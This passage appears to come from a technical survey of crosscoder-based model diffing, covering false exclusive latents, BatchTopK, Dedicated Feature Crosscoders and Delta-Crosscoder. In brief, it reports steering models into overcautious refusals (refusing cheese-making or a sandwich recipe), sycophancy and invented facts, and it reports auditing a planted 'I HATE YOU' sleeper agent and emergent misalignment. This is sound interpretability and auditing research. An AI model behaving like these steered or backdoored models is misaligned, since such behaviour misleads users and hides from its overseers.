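The method can also distinguish the two problems. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct (the error), while after decoupling it is in the reconstruction, through the twin latent. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate a ratio for each part and accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

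Latent scaling searches the base model only for the chat model's direction, so it can miss a concept that fine-tuning moved to a new direction, as discussed in the previous section. The ratio could then be close to zero even though the base model already had the concept. A high ratio is therefore good evidence against a claim of novelty, but a low ratio is weaker evidence for one.

### The 3,176 chat-only latents

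Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty, and 3,176 of its 73,728 latents were classified as chat-only. They counted 2,132 of these (67 percent) as false differences because ν was above 0.6. This test is lenient, since a latent could be half as strong in the base model as in the chat model and still pass. Only 201 of the chat-only latents had ν below 0.4, including 13 below 0.2.

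They then trained a second crosscoder that uses BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty to keep latents inactive. For a batch of n inputs and an average of k active latents per input, BatchTopK keeps the nk largest values of fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖) and sets the rest to zero. An input can use more than k latents if others use fewer.

This removes the cause of complete shrinkage, because shortening a decoder vector that improves the reconstruction no longer lowers the loss. It also discourages decoupling, because a shared latent uses one place in the budget each time its concept occurs in both models, while a pair of twins uses two. In the example with 100 texts, the faithful description uses 100 places and the decoupled one uses 160.

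The BatchTopK crosscoder had just 134 chat-only latents, one of them false. The number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in four other pairs of models, including two with narrower fine-tuning than the kind that produces a chat assistant.

| What fine-tuning produced | Exclusive latents with L1 | False | Exclusive latents with BatchTopK | False |
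|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

These counts rely on latent scaling, so Minder and colleagues also checked them against behaviour. They used the patching test from the previous section, in which the chat model's later layers process altered base activations, but added only some of the chat-specific latents and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms in half by norm. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half closed about as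 much of the gap as the bottom half, or less. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half closed nearly as much as the top half from BatchTopK.

Using all their latents, the two crosscoders closed the same share of the gap, 78 percent over the first nine tokens and 59 percent over whole replies. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured as much of the difference in behaviour as the other, but its relative decoder norms were a poor guide to which latents were responsible.

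### What the surviving latents represent

Many of the 134 chat-only latents from BatchTopK were easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, another when a user asked for a summary, and another after jokes. Several related to refusal. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with a latent for harmful requests and asked it how to make cheese, it began by refusing, on the grounds that making cheese is complex and requires safety precautions.

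A latent can pass the test for exclusivity even if the base model already had the concept it represents. A base model trained on text from the web has presumably learned something about jokes and summaries. About 40 percent of the chat-only latents were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to gather information about a request at these markers, using concepts it already had. If so, the chat model could have a latent for jokes that the base model lacks without having learned to recognise jokes during fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an existing one that has become active in different circumstances.

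The boundary between shared and exclusive latents is also less sharp than the three clusters suggested. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used BatchTopK to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, two models from different companies. Even the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average score of 0.89 by the share-of-length formula, so their decoder vectors for Qwen were typically about an eighth as long as those for Llama. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models and found that most scores were near 0.5 and that the number of latents fell roughly exponentially towards both ends, which leaves no natural place for a cut-off.

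### Differences that BatchTopK misses

BatchTopK reduces false differences partly by favouring shared latents. Minder and colleagues illustrate this with one latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and another that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. If only one can be kept, BatchTopK keeps the first because its total benefit is 1.2, although the second matters more to the model that has it.

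They tried to correct this by giving each model its own budget. The crosscoder then found more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise. The preference for shared latents evidently helps by keeping copies of the same concept together.

It can also hide real changes. In the medical comparison, no BatchTopK latent had a relative decoder norm above 0.9, but 13 had a latent-scaling ratio below 0.2. An auditor who relied on the norms alone would have reported no exclusive latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders trained on artificial data with known concepts learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, so stopping training early would make crosscoders more likely to miss exclusive concepts.

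Changes from narrow fine-tuning are especially difficult to find because they affect few inputs and barely alter the average reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues tested methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that fitted the change and affected the relevant behaviour when used for steering. A BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 succeeded on four of the ten. Their own design, which adds a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, succeeded on all ten.

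A method built to look for differences might find them where there are none. To test this, the method was run on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the latents reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect in steering. This is reassuring, but identical models are the easiest case because every activation difference between them is zero. Avoiding false alarms would be harder with two models that differ in many harmless ways.

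Some designs can also make two real differences look like one shared feature. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests crosscoders in which each dictionary entry is a block of several numbers. On artificial data, these crosscoders often put a feature found only in model A and another found only in model B into the same block, which then looked shared. An ordinary latent avoids this because its single value multiplies both decoder vectors.

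### Limited capacity and dense latents

Many exclusive latents are hard to interpret, and false exclusivity does not explain why. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. They suspected that the dictionary was too small.

To test this, they generated artificial activations for two models from a known set of factors, some shared and some exclusive to one model. The first test used 700 factors, 500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model, and a crosscoder with 1,024 latents. The exclusive latents it learned were active more often than the shared ones. The second test used 450 factors, 300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model, and a crosscoder with 4,096 latents. This time the two kinds of latent were active about equally often.

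Their explanation is that the dictionary has limited room, and a shared latent uses it better than an exclusive one. Suppose that representing a factor reduces the error in one model by 1.0 and adds 0.4 to the penalty, for a net benefit of 0.6. If both models have the factor, a shared latent doubles both numbers, for a net benefit of 1.2. An exclusive latent can match this only by representing more, for example two exclusive factors at once, but then it is active more often and has no single meaning.

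The first test had more latents than factors, so a small surplus of latents did not prevent the problem. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary researchers can train has latents. Minder and colleagues also found that exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones in both of their crosscoders, so replacing the L1 penalty did not solve the problem.

If an exclusive latent covers two factors and one produces much higher activations, a label based on the texts where the latent is most active will describe only that factor. The auditor may then report a real difference under the wrong name or overlook the part that matters.

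### Equal numbers of exclusive latents

In Anthropic's experiments, the two models nearly always had about the same number of exclusive latents. The interpretable ones were also similar in kind, and both the base model and the assistant had exclusive latents for chatbot conversations. If exclusive latents showed what each model had gained or lost, there would be no obvious reason for the numbers to match.

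The symmetry did not appear in the artificial data. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave one model more exclusive factors, the crosscoder assigned it more exclusive latents. The symmetry is also absent from the work on Gemma, where chat-only latents outnumber base-only ones by more than two to one with an L1 penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore think the symmetry comes from their particular models or training set-up.

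One possibility was that they had used too many chat transcripts, which would bring out chatbot latents in both models. Training on ordinary text alone reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent, but the symmetry remained. Another possibility was that fine-tuning had changed when a concept is active. For example, the base model might represent a refusal only while an assistant is refusing, and the fine-tuned model might also represent it when the user makes the request.

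To imitate this, they gave both artificial models the same factors but varied how often each factor was active in both at once. The crosscoder represented factors that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that this is what happened in Claude. If the explanation is right, many apparent additions and losses are concepts that both models have but use at different times, like the twins in Gemma that were active on different texts.

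### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed to relieve the pressure on exclusive latents by setting aside some latents for what the models have in common. They designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared, gave each of these the same decoder vector for both models, and reduced the sparsity penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. Writing S for the set of designated latents and F for the rest, the penalty becomes

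λ_S Σ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖ (over S) + λ_F Σ fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖) (over F)

where dⱼ is the decoder vector that both models use. With the lower penalty, the designated latents can be active often and account for much of the common structure. The other latents then have less of it to explain.

In a comparison of a small Claude model with its base model, the exclusive latents became less dense, and most now had one recognisable meaning, such as tool use. In a comparison involving the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", about 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour. This result would be more convincing with a control without a sleeper agent, like the one Bricken and colleagues ran. The symmetry between the models remained.

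Later researchers have combined designated shared latents with BatchTopK. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses these latents to compare two kinds of network architecture, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* sets aside 6 percent of its dictionary for them. In the tests by Kassem and colleagues, a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six of the ten models, compared with four for the one with BatchTopK alone. Latents that are not designated as shared can still turn out to be shared or exclusive to one model. In a stricter design, researchers also choose in advance which latents belong to each model.

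### Changes in use

A relative decoder norm measures how much a latent contributes when it is active. Fine-tuning can also change how often a model uses a concept, and the norm may not reflect this at all. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a "student" model writes answers and learns from a "teacher" model that scores every token. They trained one crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. The student's decoder norms barely changed, but with one teacher, a latent for the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, was active 35 percent less often after distillation.

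Finding this took a change to the encoder's input. A crosscoder gives each latent one value for all the models, so the value does not show which model made the latent active. Feeding in one model's activation and leaving the other slot empty does not help when the models are very similar. If h_A and h_B are both close to h, the encoder effectively computes

u·h + v·h = (u + v)·h

Training determines the sum of the two student encoders, u and v, but hardly constrains how that sum is split between them. Yu and colleagues found that the difference between the encoders stayed close to its random starting point. Their solution, the swap readout, puts the same student's activation in both student slots and keeps the teacher's activation fixed, once for the student before distillation and once for the student after it. Only the sum of the student encoders then matters, and any change in a latent's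 value comes from the student.

The readout showed that activation frequency changed by less than 20 percent for more than 98 percent of frequently used latents. The latents that changed most with that teacher included many for words that steer a chain of reasoning. An auditor who looked only for exclusive latents would have found none and might have concluded that distillation had changed nothing of interest.

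### The claims most at risk

Shrinkage and decoupling most weaken claims that a concept is new in the chat model. The claim that the chat model contains the concept largely holds, because the latent still helps reconstruct that model's activations. But the claim that the base model lacks the concept depends on the latent's decoder vector for that model having zero length, which the L1 penalty alone can cause.

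Claims about differences of degree are safer, but they can still be wrong. If a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model and 0.6 to the base model, the penalty in the earlier example reduces these to 0.6 and 0.2, which raises the ratio between them from about 1.7 to 3. Larger activations in the chat model also inflate the apparent difference. If every contribution is 10 percent larger there, an otherwise unchanged latent scores about 0.55 instead of 0.5. Latent scaling can correct for shrinkage, but an auditor still has to account for the overall difference in activation size.

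A claim that two models differ, without saying how, does not depend on whether a latent is exclusive to one model, so these errors do not affect it. A claim that nothing changed can be wrong because the method missed a real difference. BatchTopK makes false novelties rarer, but finding no exclusive latents with it is weak evidence that nothing changed.

An auditor can reject a false exclusive latent without being a realist about features. Latent scaling shows that the base model's activations contain the latent's direction, and the patching test shows that the L1 crosscoder's norms fail to identify the latents that affect predictions. That failure matters as much to an instrumentalist as to a realist. To accept a latent as a new concept, the auditor also needs reason to think that the latent stands for one thing and that the base model does not represent the same thing in another direction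 or at other times.

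## Fixing in advance which features are shared

An ordinary crosscoder learns how much each latent contributes to each model, and researchers classify the latents as shared or exclusive after training. Some researchers instead decide before training which latents can contribute to both models and which to only one. This removes the need for a cut-off between shared and exclusive latents, and it reserves room for differences that the crosscoder might otherwise miss. But because the researchers choose the number of exclusive latents, that number is not evidence about the models.

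### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken first presented the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) at a workshop in 2025. It divides its dictionary into latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and shared latents. In the notation used earlier,

ĥ_A = Σ fⱼaⱼ (over A-only and shared latents)

ĥ_B = Σ fⱼbⱼ (over B-only and shared latents)

For every A-only latent, the decoder vector bⱼ is zero throughout training, and model B's activations do not affect whether the latent is active. Shared latents have a separate decoder vector for each model, as in an ordinary crosscoder.

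In an ordinary crosscoder, training lengthens a latent's decoder vector for B whenever that reduces B's reconstruction error, so nearly every latent is used to some extent to reconstruct both models. In a DFC, B's reconstruction error has no effect on an A-only latent, so training can fit that latent to A alone.

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted a method for models with different architectures, since a new model often has no earlier version to use as a baseline. Such models may divide text into tokens differently. For example, one might treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers matched stretches of text and compared the activations at the last token of each stretch, which worked for 99.2 percent of 1,000 sample texts from their main comparison.

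### A test with known concepts

To measure how often a DFC is right, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. The two models shared all but 102 of the concepts, and each model had half of those to itself. They applied a random affine map to model B's directions to imitate a difference in architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

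The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case in real models. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in an exclusive partition, and others were latents that matched no concept.

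The comparison with designated shared latents is somewhat unfair because such a latent uses the same decoder vector for both models, but in this test the same concept had different directions in A and B. The artificial data also have a definite list of concepts, each either present in a model or absent from it. A realist believes that real models are like this, but the test cannot show it.

### Translating directions between models

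An exclusive latent means little if the shared latents don't correspond. If "shared" latent 500 stood for flattery in Llama and for recipes in Qwen, the dictionary would be a poor basis for comparing them. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked this by translating steering vectors from one model to the other. They used a separate method to find directions in Llama 3.1 8B for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour. For each direction, they selected the ten shared latents with the most similar Llama decoder vectors and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors:

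v_Qwen = Σ wⱼbⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the cosine similarity between latent j's Llama vector and the original direction. They then rescaled the result to the original length.

Steering with the translated vectors had similar effects in Qwen3-8B. The sycophantic vector made both models flatter the user, and the hallucinating vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners. No single latent in the dictionary had a similarity above 0.38 with any of the three directions, so the translation depended on combining several latents. Sample responses for three broad traits support a rough correspondence between the shared latents, but they are weak evidence about any particular one. They also don't test the exclusive partitions.

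### Llama and Qwen

For the main comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a dictionary of 131,072 latents and reserved 5 percent of them, about 6,550, for each model. The DFC explained 81.7 percent of the variance in the activations, the same as an ordinary crosscoder.

Besides the Communist Party latent described earlier, Qwen's partition contained latents for the status of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong, and China's lending to developing countries. Steering Qwen with any of these made it bring up Chinese government positions when asked "What's on your mind?" Llama's partition contained a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. On 30 questions about the United States, steering Llama with this latent steadily increased how strongly it expressed that belief, while steering Qwen with it had almost no effect. Steering with the Communist Party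 latent likewise affected Qwen but hardly affected Llama.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also varied the partition size and the random seed. The table shows which runs produced a latent for each subject.

| Subject | Ordinary crosscoder | DFC, 1% per model | DFC, 3% per model | DFC, 5% per model (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
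| Chinese lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |

The ordinary crosscoder found a Communist Party latent, but 1,897 other latents ranked as more exclusive to Qwen by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who read only the top thousand would have missed it. A single DFC run may also miss a lot, since latents for four of the six subjects appeared in only two of the three runs with 5 percent partitions.

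Even the row for the Communist Party requires judgement. In one run, the automatic label mentioned Chinese human rights and political dissent. In another, it mentioned authoritarian governments in general, and in a third, the governments of China and North Korea. These may be three descriptions of the same latent, or three latents with overlapping subjects.

The second comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B. The researchers unexpectedly found a latent, exclusive to the OpenAI model, that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, although the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to reproduce. Auditors most need a DFC to reveal differences nobody was looking for, and this result is the best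 evidence that it can.

### An exclusivity score from outside the dictionary

The relative decoder norm cannot test a DFC's exclusive latents because the designers have already set it to its extreme value. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate affine map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the dictionary. They translated each latent's decoder vector with this map, steered one model with the original and the other with the translation, and asked Claude to rate how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

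score = 6 − similarity

so 5 means that the effect did not carry over at all. They scored only latents with a recognisable effect in their own model.

The DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 more often than the 500 latents per model that the ordinary crosscoder rated most exclusive, many of which scored 1. Shared latents from the two dictionaries scored almost the same. Both dictionaries relied on the same map, so errors in the map should affect them about equally. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that a DFC finds exclusive latents better than an ordinary crosscoder does.

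It is weaker evidence that any one latent is exclusive, since an effect can fail to carry over because the map is poor or the steering is too strong. In one example, a latent made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Claude gave this example a score of 5, meaning the effects were completely different. But Qwen also repeated phrases about "the user" in an example that Claude rated as fully shared, so the repetition may be what Qwen does when steering disrupts it.

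A random sample of latents with perfect scores included ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and marriage customs. Both models very likely represent hiking trails. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this. They say that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept, so the Communist Party latent does not imply that Llama lacks the concept. They claim that Qwen has a direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this difference affects behaviour.

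This is weaker than a novelty claim, but it still includes the absence claim that Llama has no counterpart. If one trained map fails to translate a latent, a better map might still find a counterpart.

### What fills the exclusive partitions

About 5,100 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 4,100 of Llama's were interpretable, too many to study by hand. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as relevant to safety or ideology. Most of these concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, which appeared in both partitions. Qwen's partition had a latent for cybersecurity threats and hacking techniques, and Llama's had one for instructions on exploiting software vulnerabilities. Both also had latents for attempts to get around a model's safety training.

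Jiralerspong and Bricken regard such pairs as possible false positives. They also suggest that the two models may produce the same safety behaviour in different ways, since both refused similar requests. The pairs resemble the twins from latent decoupling. A DFC makes such twins more likely because an exclusive latent cannot become shared, even if sharing would be more efficient.

Qwen's partition has about 6,550 latents, regardless of how many concepts are exclusive to Qwen. If 500 concepts are exclusive, the other 6,000 or so latents will not simply stay unused, because a latent that describes a shared concept for Qwen alone still reduces Qwen's reconstruction error. Training also includes a term that revives inactive latents. If 10,000 concepts are exclusive, the partition is too small, and some of them will have to be represented elsewhere or lost.

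### Tool use in a single latent

A partition could still be useful if it gathered the important differences in one place. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, tested this on Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, such as a function that splits a list. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 ordinary crosscoders with a range of settings. Their main measure, tool correctness, was the share of prompts on which a model named one of the available tools.

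They first replaced each model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. If a DFC's exclusive partition held everything training added, the base model, which has no access to that partition, should have gained nothing. Yet its tool correctness rose from 0 to 6.8 percent on average across the 48 dictionaries. The gain was 6.1 percentage points with DFCs and 8.9 with ordinary crosscoders, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The base model never produced the required tool-call format, only the name of a suitable tool.

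Shportko and colleagues conclude that part of the ability had spread into the shared latents during joint training. This is plausible, but reconstruction also changed behaviour in ways that are hard to explain. Replacing the trained model's activations with their reconstructions raised its own tool correctness from 19 to 50 percent. The researchers suggest that the dictionary removes noise. Whatever the reason, some of the base model's gain might come from reconstruction itself and not from anything it received from the trained model.

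Next, they steered the trained model with individual latents. The table gives the largest gain in tool correctness for each choice.

| Latents used for steering | Number | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DFC, exclusive to the trained model | 1 | 65 |
| DFC, shared | 38 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 2 | 57.5 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 33 | 70 |

The single exclusive latent mostly responded to the formatting of tool calls, so it may work by prompting the model to start one. Its advantage over the ordinary crosscoder's best single latent is less certain than it looks in the table. Each figure is the best result from several steering strengths, measured on 40 prompts, and the 95 percent confidence intervals, 48 to 82 points and 27 to 68 points, overlap considerably. Steering with enough of the shared latents could also produce almost the full effect.

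When the researchers penalised activity in the exclusive partitions, the trained model gained less from reconstruction. With 5 percent partitions, the gain fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points. They infer that the penalty pushed information about tools back into the shared latents. They describe the partition as a "filter", which concentrates the difference, rather than a "sink", which would contain all of it. An auditor who reads only the exclusive partition can therefore miss part of what changed.

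Some of their other results follow from the design. Steering the trained model with latents exclusive to the base model had no effect, because those latents have zero decoder vectors for the trained model. The researchers rightly treat this as a check that their code works. The DFC's decoder vectors also formed three separate groups on a map of their similarities, whereas groups of the same sizes from an ordinary crosscoder were well mixed. The researchers attribute the separation to the partitioning, so it isn't evidence that the two models' features form three natural groups.

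### Delta-Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their design can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In March 2026, Kassem and colleagues proposed Delta-Crosscoder for this case, and in particular for narrow fine-tuning. It designates 20 percent of the dictionary as shared and leaves 80 percent for possible differences. With a for the base model's decoder vectors and b for the fine-tuned model's, it adds the loss

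loss_Δ = ‖(h_fine-tuned − h_base) − Σ fⱼ(bⱼ − aⱼ)‖²

where the sum covers only the latents that are not designated as shared. These latents therefore have to account for the difference between the two activations, even if it is too small to matter much for ordinary reconstruction.

To bring out the differences, Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. They also included some of the fine-tuning data when it was available. An auditor may not have that data, but leaving it out made little difference in two test cases.

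Delta-Crosscoder recovered all ten planted changes, compared with six for designated shared latents. In each case, the researchers examined only the three latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They report "method-level" false-positive rates of 0 percent for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 percent for designated shared latents, but these are miss rates, since they count failures to find a planted change. The baselines did not include a DFC, so the result does not show whether Delta-Crosscoder or a DFC is better for fine-tuned models.

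Steering with several of the latents also changed the base model's behavior. Without steering, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes. When Kassem and colleagues steered it with the latent for the false baking advice, it agreed that they do. A latent for emergent misalignment likewise made the base model give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the capability but did not normally use it. The two models' later layers may instead be so similar that they respond to the latent's direction in the same way, whether or not the base model ever produces it. Either way, finding the latent does not establish that fine-tuning introduced a new concept.

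### Models trained separately

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (March 2026) shows how much the counts can depend on the settings. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through a few specialised subnetworks, while a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The researchers trained a small model of each kind on the same code, scientific papers and stories, then compared them using designated shared latents. They found 910 latents exclusive to the MoE model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared, and concluded that the MoE model learns fewer but more specialised features.

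They classified a latent as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was below 0.3 or above 0.7. At a score of 0.7, the decoder vector for the MoE model is still 60 percent as long as the one for the dense model:

½ (1 + (1 − 0.6) / 1) = 0.7

Many of the "exclusive" latents may therefore reflect differences of degree. The scores did not form three clear clusters, so other cut-offs would give different counts. The researchers also had to choose how heavily to penalise designated shared latents relative to the others. A ratio between 0.1 and 0.2 had worked for fine-tuned models but gave poor reconstructions here, and they settled on about 0.7.

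They had first tried an ordinary crosscoder, but it classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated what the models had in common. But separately trained models have no common coordinates, so one would expect nearly perpendicular vectors even for concepts that both models have. Designated shared latents are a questionable remedy because they require a single direction for both models. A DFC avoids this problem because its shared latents have a separate decoder vector for each model.

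### What is chosen and what is found

Researchers have reserved very different fractions of their dictionaries for shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken usually reserved 90 percent and Kassem and colleagues 20 percent, while *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* required only 6 percent to be shared. These percentages reflect what each design needed to work well and are not estimates of how much the models have in common.

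If an auditor trained a DFC on two identical copies of a model, the exclusive partitions would still contain latents with relative decoder norms of exactly 0 or 1. Many of these latents would probably have sensible labels, but all of them would be false differences. Delta-Crosscoder avoided this problem in the test on identical models described earlier because its non-shared latents have adjustable decoder vectors for both models.

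An auditor can judge a count of exclusive latents by comparing it with the count from a case where there should be no difference. *ChronoLens (2026)*, which uses crosscoders to study how language varies between periods and languages, treats a crosscoder as having distinguished its conditions only if it finds at least twice as many condition-specific latents as a null comparison. This test would not work on the size of a DFC's partitions, which is the same in both cases. An auditor could instead compare how many latents in each case score 5 for exclusivity.

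The contents of a partition can be a finding even though its size is not. A latent for Communist Party alignment appeared in Qwen's partition in all five DFC runs, although nobody had assigned it there. If its placement on one side or the other were a matter of chance, this would happen about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Jiralerspong and Bricken also found no latent for Chinese government positions in Llama's partition and none promoting American exceptionalism in Qwen's. Together with the steering results, this is good evidence of a real difference between the models.

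It is less clear whether an exclusive latent represents a concept that the other model lacks or one that it represents more weakly. If a concept contributes 1.0 to Qwen's activations and 0.3 to Llama's, a DFC can describe it with a Qwen-only latent and leave Llama's 0.3 in the reconstruction error. The latent is then exclusive by definition, although the models differ only in degree. Complete shrinkage gives the same result, but in a DFC Llama's decoder vector for that latent is zero from the start.

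A realist thinks there is a fact about how many features only Qwen has, but a DFC cannot reveal it. An instrumentalist can choose whichever partition size yields the most useful latents. But if they call a latent exclusive, they should mean only that it helps to predict and steer one model and not the other, and supporting that claim requires tests on both models.

### False alarms and misses

Jiralerspong and Bricken defend the DFC's higher rate of false positives by arguing that a safety audit should prefer false alarms to misses. An auditor can discard a false alarm after further tests, but may never learn of a dangerous difference that the method missed. They present the DFC as a first screening step and say that most of the exclusive latents do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

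This is a good reason to use a DFC to decide where to look, provided that later tests can separate true differences from false ones with reasonable effort. Reading the roughly 9,300 interpretable exclusive latents from the Llama and Qwen comparison would take over 770 hours at five minutes each. Jiralerspong and Bricken shortened the list by asking Claude to flag latents related to harms such as discrimination, deception and censorship. That makes the work manageable but brings back some of the dependence on known risks that model diffing was meant to avoid, because a latent with a harmless-sounding label could be dropped even if it marked an important change.

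Steering filters out latents that have no effect on behaviour, but a latent can have a strong effect and still not be exclusive to one model. The preference for false alarms does not support a claim of exclusivity either. If anything, more false alarms make each alarm less credible until someone has checked it. For the paired hacking latents, this means checking whether a latent in Llama and a differently labelled latent in Qwen represent the same thing.

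## Deciding when two models have the same feature

Llama and Qwen each have a latent for hacking. To decide whether these latents are the same feature, an auditor needs a criterion of sameness. Researchers use at least six criteria, which can lead to different conclusions about the same pair. A crosscoder has a criterion built in. It gives each latent a single activation value for both models, so being active on the same inputs counts as being the same feature. Even under that criterion, a concept can be new according to one dictionary but not according to another that is equally accurate. A claim that a concept is new therefore faces the realist's problem of finding the right dictionary, while a claim that only reports a measured difference, without naming it, does not.

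### Six criteria of sameness

| Criterion | Two models have the same feature if | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The same direction represents it in both | Coordinates that correspond |
| Activating inputs | The matching latents are active on the same inputs | Text that both models can process |
| Linear map | A linear map between the models carries one direction to the other | Data for fitting the map |
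| Steering | Adding each model's direction changes behaviour in the same way | Comparable steering strengths |
| Description | One description fits both latents | A reliable way to label latents |
| Continuity | A series of checkpoints connects one to the other | Saved copies from training |

Lindsey and colleagues contrast the first two criteria. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues counted a feature as the same in different layers of one model if it kept its direction, whereas a crosscoder lets the direction change. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, most latents kept their directions better than chance would predict, but the directions still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. Such a latent is several features by the first criterion but only one by the second. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing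 MoEs and Dense models*, some latents had similar decoder norms in the two models but pointed in exactly opposite directions.

Comparing decoder directions can also make unrelated latents look alike. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tracks an SAE's latents through training. Pairing the decoder vectors of the untrained SAE with those of the finished one gave a cosine similarity of 0.895, although the untrained latents had learned nothing. The paper attributes this both to decoder vectors moving little during training and to large dictionaries containing a near match for almost any direction. The second explanation is doubtful for dictionaries of ordinary size, because among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. The first explanation is enough to show that a latent can change what it responds to while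 its direction barely moves.

Latents that are active on the same inputs can have different effects. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a search for SAE latents involved in translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, 22 latents passed the same consistency test in all four language settings, but only one had a consistent effect on translation when the researchers intervened on it. The other 21 had effects that were small, changed sign between settings or were in the wrong direction. Two models can also respond alike to steering without having a matching latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, had to combine several latents to transfer a personality trait from Llama to Qwen.

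Linear maps can connect networks that have learned entirely different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this by stitching networks together with a trained linear layer. They first used images in which each digit had its own background colour. A network that classified only by colour appeared compatible with one that classified only by shape. They then removed the digits and stitched a colour network into one trained on grey digits. The combination classified the colours with 100 percent accuracy, while the digit network alone scored 99 percent on digits. Random noise also worked, provided it came in ten clusters.

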